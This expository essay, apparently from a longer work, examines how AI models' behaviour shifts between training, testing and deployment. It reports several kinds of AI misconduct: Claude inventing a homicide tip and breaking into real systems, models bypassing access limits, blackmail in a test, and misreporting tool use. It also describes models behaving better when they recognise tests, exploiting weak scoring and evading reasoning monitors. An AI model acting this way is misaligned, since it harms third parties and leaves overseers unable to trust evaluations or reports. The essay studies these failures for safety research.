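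Another measure of novelty is whether familiar parts occur in a new combination. River-crossing puzzles are common, and so are boats with plenty of room, but few people write a river-crossing puzzle with a boat big enough to make it trivial. This measure shows what is new about the question, but someone has to decide what counts as a part.

Most long inputs combine familiar ideas in new ways. If there were only 10,000 familiar ideas, they would form about 1.4 × 10²¹ different sets of six. A document that mentions 100 of the ideas contains about 1.2 billion such sets, so even 3.2 billion documents with no sets in common would cover less than 0.3% of the total. Pretraining can therefore include nearly every idea a model will encounter and still include very few of the possible combinations.

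### Why nearly every point lies outside the data

A geometric argument seems to show that almost everything a model encounters is new. The convex hull of a set of data points consists of all their weighted averages, meaning every point

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ,

where no weight λ is negative and the weights sum to 1. For points on a line, the hull is the stretch from the smallest to the largest. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Researchers often call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation, and many have assumed that neural networks work well because they interpolate.

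Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in data with more than about 100 dimensions, interpolation almost never happens. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will almost certainly fall inside the hull of n earlier points only if

n > 2^(d/2) / d.

For 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion points. A small colour photograph, 32 pixels on each side, has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. The number of photographs needed would have more than 450 digits.

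This is because volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. The outermost 1% of a ball's radius holds 3% of its volume in three dimensions, 63% in 100 dimensions and over 99.99% in 1,000.

The same happens with real images. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network to convert photographs from CIFAR, a standard collection, into lists of 512 numbers, then examined small random selections of those numbers. The share of test photographs that fell inside the hull of the training photographs was 92% with 10 numbers, 21% with 20, and zero with 30.

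Yet neural networks classify such test photographs very accurately, so lying outside the hull does not predict failure. Nor does it indicate a distribution shift, since the test and training photographs come from the same source. Strange inputs can also lie inside the hull. For example, the average of a training photograph of a dog and one of a bridge lies inside it, but looks like a double exposure and may resemble nothing in the data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that test images lie outside the hull, but calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited".

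So the geometry is no reason to expect a model to misbehave in deployment, but it weakens the reassuring idea that a model trained on enough text only fills the gaps between examples it has seen.

### Altered tasks and easy questions

In 2023, two teams found that language models did much worse on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules, for example asking for addition in base 9 instead of base 10. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure was the same. These results suggested that the models relied partly on having seen similar answers before.

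Models have improved a great deal since. SimpleBench is a test of over 200 questions, including trick questions like the shepherdess's. Its human score is 83.7%, based on a sample of nine people. Its makers used to note on its website that this was better than every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed that claim out.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), provides the best recent evidence on close variants of easy questions. The researchers wrote new questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then expanded each remaining question into a family of four close variants and tested 18 models on the resulting 544 questions.

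The five best models on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). For the weakest of the 18 models, the share of question families (a question and its variants) it could solve at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved consistently.

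This result could occur even if the variants were no harder than the original questions. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on easy questions in general. Still, the exam shows that the best models can answer previously unpublished questions, though not with complete reliability.

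Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. One possible reason is that people seldom write down what everyone can see, so even a large body of text can leave out familiar things. Very few sentences on the internet describe which of several mugs is steaming, for example. Poor image processing could also produce these errors, and the exam was not designed to distinguish between these causes.

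### A proof that was not in the data

Models can also produce work far beyond anything in their training data. In December 2026 Anthropic published a solution by Claude to the invariant subspace problem, which is about operators. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space while keeping straight lines straight and the origin fixed. In a space with a finite number of dimensions (two or more, with complex numbers as coordinates), every operator has some smaller flat slice through the origin whose points stay in the slice. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether the same holds in the simplest space with infinitely many dimensions, for operators that cannot stretch distances without limit.

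Claude proved in a five-page paper that not every bounded operator on ℓ² has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace, by constructing a counterexample. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that the operator is approximated by a series of simpler ones that act on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. If the final operator had such a subspace, a contradiction would follow. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026) reports that the formal version of the proof passed three separate proof checkers.

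No training text can have contained this answer, and some may have contained the opposite one, since two papers from 2023 claimed that every such operator leaves a slice in place. But the proof is related to earlier work. Nine days before completing it, Claude read a construction that OpenAI had used in October for an easier version of the problem. OpenAI's method kept the building blocks of its operator separate, and Claude's key change was to link copies of the same block through small disturbances. The result is a very productive new combination of largely familiar parts.

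A solution that looks new can also be recalled from training data. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 were already in earlier papers. Recall cannot explain the proof in the article's title, which runs to 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code. Even a model's developers can fail to foresee such a result. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, but in August, after it had made progress on a related question, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) said that the company did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof.

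These proofs count both for and against the comparison with evolution. They confirm that a model can stay competent well outside its data, so novelty alone need not make it fail. They also mean that the range of human text does not limit what a model can do, and a model that can find new proofs may also find courses of action nobody has thought of. A computer can check every step of a proof, but developers have no such check for whether they would want an unfamiliar action.

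### Three kinds of coverage

Suppose an AI agent that does a company's accounts discovers that its manager has been stealing. Training could have prepared it for this in three different ways. People often conflate them when they say that a model has "seen everything".

- **Facts and skills.** The agent has learned bookkeeping rules, how thieves disguise payments and how to send an email.
- **Descriptions of conduct.** It has read news reports, novels and court cases about people who reported a theft, ignored it or blackmailed the thief.
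- **Its own trained conduct.** In post-training, it may have faced similar situations itself, with developers or a reward model scoring what it did.

Pretraining provides facts, skills and descriptions of behavior in enormous quantities. It teaches the agent that honest employees report thefts and that blackmailers demand money, but not which of them to act like. The agent's conduct depends much more on post-training, which uses far less data. In OLMo 2, post-training supplied 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens, or about one in 2,900.

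That figure understates the influence of post-training, which comes last and can change a model's behaviour with little data. It also leaves out most of the text a model generates during reinforcement learning. But it does show that the breadth of pretraining is mostly evidence of what a model knows rather than how it will behave. Claude Opus 4 had presumably been trained on thousands of condemnations of blackmail, but it still resorted to blackmail in a test.

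Humans have a similar gap, since sucralose still tastes good to people who know it has no calories. If the taste for sweetness is the right comparison, the variety that matters most for an AI is in the situations where developers rewarded its conduct.

### Understanding friendliness and being friendly

Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same distinction in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare a language model in pretraining to a mind in a box that is told to predict a conversation between two creatures utterly unlike itself, with trillions of examples to learn from. The mind could become very good at this without coming to resemble the creatures. In their view, a model can likewise predict or imitate what friendly people do without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

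Pretraining alone doesn't give a model a single character, because the same model predicts the next line of a kind nurse and of a con man, and it can't have the character of both. The obvious objection is that developers then use post-training to reward the model for acting as a helpful and honest assistant. This training can draw on concepts of help and honesty that the model learned in pretraining, so developers need only enough examples for the model to connect its own behaviour to a concept that already covers situations they never thought of. Natural selection couldn't work this way, because human ancestors evolved their drives long before anyone had a concept of genetic fitness.

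Barnett and colleagues compare training a model to raising a child in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest. The child will very probably come to think so too. They conclude that people "do get what you train for", and that gradient descent resembles this kind of learning more than it resembles evolution. S.K. replies that cultures have also condemned sex outside marriage, and plenty of people raised in them have had it anyway. Condemning sex outside marriage opposes a strong existing drive, whereas few people are born with an urge to charge interest. A pretrained model has no evolved drives to resist what developers teach it, but reinforcement learning may give it drives that do, such as a tendency to do whatever earns a high score.

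Experiments support the idea that post-training works through general concepts. Teaching a model to write insecure code also made it praise Nazis, which would be very odd if training changed only the behaviour it rewarded. Samyani and Jozdien found that rewarding good traits had a similarly broad effect. But training does not always connect a concept to behaviour in every setting. Anthropic's cheating model still misbehaved as an agent after safety training on chats, presumably because the training had tied its concept of honesty to its behaviour only in chat.

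## Measured gaps between training, testing and use

To measure how far a model's behaviour in use departs from its behaviour in training and testing, a researcher would want to see its training data, its test results from before release, and its conversations with real users. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies sees all three. The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training data, but the companies behind the most widely used models generally keep theirs secret. They also keep some of their tests private, and they can't simply publish users' conversations, which contain a lot of personal information. As a result, most of the evidence comes from companies studying their own products.

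### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Safety tests usually consist of difficult or provocative prompts, which can show that a model is capable of misbehaving but give little idea of how often it will in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to estimate that frequency at OpenAI by replaying real conversations.

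Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The researchers take a random sample of users' conversations with GPT-5.2, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model measures how often each kind already on a list appears. Those rates are the forecast for GPT-5.4. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on GPT-5.4's real conversations to check the forecast.

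The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 categories of behavior, some involving forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and others involving dishonesty, such as telling the user that a task is complete when it isn't. All are rare. The most common in GPT-5.4's real conversations was presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicated that it was not, which happened in about 322 of every 100,000 replies.

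Only the GPT-5.4 forecast came close to being a real prediction. Williams and colleagues recorded it before the model's release, then improved the simulation and recorded a new forecast after the release but before looking at the results. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a collection of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, for testing new models. Williams and colleagues were able to compare this method with the simulation in 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate of a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). For example, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 replies when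 GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. The simulation predicted a rise, but the challenging prompts produced no extremist content from either model. Smaller changes were harder for the simulation to predict. Across all 27 cases, it was right in 20 and the challenging prompts were right in 16.

Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three models, the logarithms of the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2.

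Williams and colleagues made that comparison formally, scoring each forecast by

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the predicted rate, N is the number of replies checked and K is the number that contained the misbehaviour. The loss is lowest when p equals K/N, and it is especially high when p is close to zero for something that turns out to be fairly common. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so it was no better overall than assuming unchanged rates.

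The simulation was more useful for categories whose rates changed more. Its forecasts were closer to the real rates than the old rates were in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. For example, GPT-5.2 misreported what its tools had done in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. The rate of presenting known falsehoods as true rose only from 268 to 322, but the simulation predicted a fall to 127.

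The simulation predicted rates better than challenging prompts did in 6 of 9 categories, which was barely statistically significant. But Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the results, so they do not count this as a confirmed prediction.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been a much better guess. The fault had appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later showed that an audit of simulated replies would have found it before release. This is the best evidence that the method can reveal a fault nobody was looking for, though it is only one example and the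 fault was fairly common.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations with the new model differ from their conversations with the old one, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Let r(5.4) be the real rate of some misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations in the simulation, and r(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it continues its own. Then

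r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left-hand side is the forecast's total error. The first ratio on the right compares old and new conversations within the same simulation, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies in the same conversations, so it measures how unrealistic the simulation is. The two can partly cancel, for instance if the old conversations make a fault look too common and the simulation makes it look too rare.

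The unrealistic simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the simulation had matched the real product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

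This result favours the critics of the evolutionary comparison. The covariate shift between GPT-5 models was mild. What people asked changed from one model to the next, but not enough to make the older conversations a bad guide. But the study covers only a few months of one product, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence about models that suddenly gain new abilities to act. The study also compares one period of use with another, so it doesn't measure how far either departs from the training data.

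Older conversations can still be useful for forecasting how often a model will misbehave. WildChat is a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, when researchers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had three of the GPT-5 models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average forecast based on them was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI conversations. In 64% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

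Outside researchers could therefore use public chats to make rough forecasts about commercial models. They would also have to work without a model's full reasoning, which companies don't let outsiders read. When the grader could not see the reasoning, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

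The main sample also leaves out much of the use in which a mistake could have serious consequences. It contains no conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, or from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Williams and colleagues also excluded staff conversations, chats with attached files, temporary chats, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well use temporary chats for the questions they most want to keep private, so the sample could miss some sensitive subjects.

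### Simulating an agent's surroundings

A saved conversation is enough to test a chatbot's next reply, but an agent's next action also depends on files, websites and other programs. Testing an unreleased agent on the real ones could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the result of each command instead of running it.

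They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with Codex. To make the invented results more realistic, they let the second model see the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of earlier commands and their results. They also gave it read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then tried to tell each session's real ending from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But GPT-5.4 was also the model inventing the results, so a more capable judge might still notice a difference. OpenAI has since adopted the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour from simulated Codex sessions.

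Roboticists have long dealt with this problem, which they call the simulation-to-reality gap. A robot that walks well in a simulator may fall over on a real floor. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the idea to agents built on language models. They define the gap as an agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in reality, and trace it to differences in four things:

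- what the agent observes, since test users write clean English and real ones make typing errors or paste in irrelevant text;
- what actions it can take, since a test may offer a few distinct tools and a real company several with nearly the same name;
- what happens after it acts, since simulated tools usually work at once and real ones may time out or return half an answer;
- what it earns reward for, since a test may score only whether the agent finished the job and a customer also cares about time and cost.

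Their figures concern what the agent observes. They cite a study in which agents received requests in several languages but had to use tools that expected English values. The table gives the share of faulty tool calls that Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
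| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in the details in the user's language. For example, an agent asked in Chinese about the weather in Beijing might enter the city's name in Chinese characters when the tool accepts only "Beijing". Every model made fewer errors with Igbo, a Nigerian language with far less text online, than with Chinese, so unfamiliarity with the language can't be the main cause. The models presumably knew both Chinese and the tools' conventions, but had trouble when a task combined them. Newer models may do better.

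Roboticists narrow the gap by domain randomisation, varying the simulator's conditions so much that the robot can't depend on any particular set. Developers could do the same for a language-model agent by adding typing errors, failed connections and duplicate tools. This would extend the critics' remedy of diverse training data to the agent's whole surroundings. Liu and colleagues propose it as a research programme, so they can't yet say how much of the gap it would close.

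### One model in many systems

Even a perfect test of a model would not settle how a product built on it behaves. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express this as

B = f(M, S, C).

The behaviour of a deployed AI system can depend on the model, on what developers build around it, such as its instructions, memory and tools, and on the context, including who uses the system and who supervises it. Testing the model alone cannot show how the system will behave unless the other two factors are fixed or make no difference.

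One example is a pair of medical assistants that use the same model. The first passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second is much safer, but testing the model alone could not distinguish them.

Vishwarupe and colleagues then had two trained coders examine 16 widely used benchmarks. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting users influence how the model reaches an answer. To see whether these omissions matter, the researchers tested three models with four sets of instructions and scored the 180 resulting transcripts. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for doing so from 0.42 to 2, the maximum. GPT-4o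 scored 0.33 under all four sets. Developers therefore cannot assume a precaution that works with one model will also work with its replacement.

They consider the objection that companies already monitor their products in use, and reply that figures such as clicks and retention measure whether a product serves the company, not whether users can verify its output. OpenAI's simulation partly addresses this concern for ChatGPT, because it uses real users' messages in settings close to those of the product. But a hospital that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model has different instructions, tools and users, so it would have to make its own measurements.

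The benchmark audit concerns helpfulness more than dangerous conduct, but the formula applies to both. Different criteria would also have revealed other omissions. After safety training, the Anthropic model behaved well in chat but badly in agentic tasks, which is a case of the same M with a different S.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Developers can make a test completely realistic by connecting the agent to the live internet, but its mistakes then affect other people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several such mistakes. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. They also used link-shortening services to get past limits on their own web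 tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States.

Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, one page was about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the message as spam and nobody investigated it.

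Anthropic attributes the mistake partly to its own instructions. It had told Claude never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Most people would not need a rule to know that they should not invent evidence about a murder. Claude had surely read enough about police work to know this too, so the failure resembles cases in which a model knows how it should behave but does not act on that knowledge.

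Nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks, until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. The police called the delay "unacceptable". ChatGPT's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it appeared in their own conversations, whereas an agent working through random websites at night has no user to complain.

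Anthropic notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the government responded by taking a more active stance. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than some cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year.

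*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude's mistake therefore came partly from reasonably believing what it had been told. This does not fully explain the behaviour, however. When Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of doing real harm. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

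The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience without any configuration error. It deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

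Anthropic's first search for the incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which happened in January but was not found until August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Retraining can correct a fault quickly, but these cases show that a fault can go unnoticed for months.

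### Models that recognise tests

Claude mistook a real network for an exercise. A model can also correctly recognize an exercise and behave better than it would in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. It creates a distribution shift between testing and use, even when the task is the same, because some feature of the test reveals that it is a test.

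Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test. They also looked in the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or judge the work.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
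|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning includes metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The ranges cover different groups of tests. On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. This is probably the simulation's clearest advantage, since a real user's message contains few signs of a test.

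The near-perfect recognition of traditional tests is less alarming than it looks. The fresh copy was asked directly where the transcript came from, and it relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The model that took the test may never have considered that question. Metagaming is more worrying because the model is thinking about its judges while it works. It appeared in at least 62% of samples from the alignment tests, where a monitor judged that it affected the model's decisions more often than in the replayed conversations.

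Some models behave differently when they think they are in a test. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to assess whether its situation was real before it acted. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. This comparison does not prove that the belief caused the behaviour, since something else about a scenario could have influenced both.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a more direct experiment, using a programming task with a tempting shortcut. The prompts differed only in whether they included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line hardly affected Claude Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the rate fell from 34% to 7%.

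Suppose a model misbehaves in 7% of tasks that it takes for tests and in 34% of other tasks. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in

0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7% of tests, and

0.05 × 7% + 0.95 × 34% ≈ 32.7% of real tasks.

Its developers would underestimate the problem by a factor of more than three, though every test result was correct.

peralice stresses that these findings are tentative. They come from a couple of days' work and mostly from one environment. But they may explain a puzzling pattern in peralice's wider benchmark, in which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next most honest model about 30%. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 a different task whose scoring had real weaknesses, it exploited them. peralice suspects that the new model misleads people and exploits weak scoring about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 does, and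 has mainly improved at avoiding traps that it can distinguish from normal work.

OpenAI has had similar difficulties. Its GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November 2026, showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026; reviewed in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model also took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. Its greater awareness makes that improvement harder to interpret, because it could come from better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. Recognition can't have improved every result, however, because in two tests the model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

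Replaying real conversations reduces the problem for now. The method also relies on graders that read the model's reasoning to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models' reasoning may be harder to read, or that the models may learn to hide their intentions. A model that reasoned about its judges without writing that reasoning down would score well on two of their three measures.

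### Rare and high-stakes cases

Even an undetectable simulation can reveal only what happens in the conversations it replays. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed they would notice any fault that occurred at least ten times. A fault that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so they could rule out new faults more common than that with some confidence. They would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million replies, but it would occur about a hundred times a day in a product that produced a hundred million replies daily.

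Even one occurrence of the worst failures may be too many. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it. Developers would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance.

The developers could do better by concentrating on the conversations where trouble is most likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose all the catastrophic failures occur in the 1% of conversations where the model has access to critical systems. The failure rate there is one in 100,000, so replaying about 300,000 of those conversations would give the same 95% chance. Dividing the measured rate by 100 would then give the rate for all conversations. This is importance weighting again, so it works only if the developers already have examples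 of the high-risk conversations.

The simulation also generates only one reply at a time. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, so this limit may matter little for ordinary chat. But a single-reply simulation would miss a fault that develops over weeks of work, or cheating that spreads from one agent to another.

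These measurements give the critics good evidence about everyday use. People's requests to chatbots change slowly, and even conversations from years earlier are a fair guide to how a new model will behave. The evidence for agents is less reassuring, because small differences in language, tools or instructions can change what they do, and their developers have sometimes learned of these changes months later. The studies don't measure what a more capable model would do with an opportunity that no earlier model had, because old conversations contain no such opportunity.

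## New situations that a capable agent creates for itself

People caused most of what is new in the human environment, which is the best reason for calling humans an outlier among animals. But other organisms also change the conditions they live in, which biologists call niche construction. Beavers dam streams, and termites build mounds that keep their young at a steady temperature. In a 2003 book, John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman argue that niche construction influences evolution as well as resulting from it. A dam changes the river, plants and soil around it, so it also changes which traits help a beaver survive. Dairy farming likewise favoured people who could digest milk as adults.

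### Surroundings that suit their builder

In *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, Laland and Brown (2006) argue that humans usually remain well suited to their surroundings even though they change them quickly, because animals tend to build what suits them. Earthworms, for example, descend from aquatic animals and still have bodies suited to water. They can live on land because their tunnelling changes the soil so that they can draw more water from it. Similarly, clothes, fires and air conditioning keep human skin at roughly the temperature it has always been.

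When people create a problem for themselves, they can often invent a remedy. Measles and typhoid spread in crowded towns, whose inhabitants eventually built drains and treated the water. If no remedy appears, selection may act instead. Some Kwa-speaking yam farmers in West Africa cleared forest, and mosquitoes bred in the water that collected there. Malaria increased, and a gene variant that protects people who carry one copy of it became more common. Laland and Brown cite a survey of wild species which found that selection of typical strength would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or 0.04 standard deviations per generation. That is close to the rate measured in Iceland, and much too slow to deal with the inventions of the past two centuries.

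Their main evidence is that the human population grew rapidly after people left the conditions in which their drives had evolved. If modern behaviour were mostly bad for reproduction, they write, the population should dwindle, and in 2006 they saw no prospect of a decline. This evidence has since weakened, because humanity has probably fallen below replacement fertility and the United Nations expects the population to peak this century.

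Laland and Brown accept that the taste for salt, fat and sugar is an exception to their argument, and it shows where that argument fails. A warm house is pleasant and also keeps babies alive, so people who build for comfort also help their genes. A sweetened drink is just as pleasant but does much less for reproduction. Engineered foods also differ from termite mounds in how they were selected. Termites that built poor mounds left fewer young, so natural selection improved the mounds, whereas food firms keep whatever sells.

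An AI that remade its surroundings would presumably also make them suit itself. People would benefit if the AI's drives matched what its developers intended and still did in the new surroundings. Laland and Brown's argument is therefore reassuring only to someone who already trusts the AI's drives.

### Retraining on data that the model helped to create

A deployed model can alter its own future training data without having any drives at all. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed. If it depends on θ, each round of retraining follows the rule

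θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ).

A stable point is a value of θ that retraining leaves unchanged. A model at this point is the best possible model for the data it brings about.

A one-variable example, adapted from a biased coin in the paper, shows how this works. Suppose a news site predicts how often sports fans will click on its main sports story. They would click 70% of the time if the site paid no attention to its predictions. In fact, it displays the story more prominently to people it expects to click, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises the click rate by a quarter of a point. Let θ be the prediction minus 50%. Retraining then gives

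θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ, with μ = 20 points and ε = 0.25.

The first model predicts 70%, and 75% of fans click. The second predicts 75%, and 76.25% click. The distance to the stable point shrinks by three quarters with each new model, and the predictions settle at θ = μ/(1 − ε), which is 26.7 points above 50%, or a click rate of 76.7%.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable point if

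ε < γ/β.

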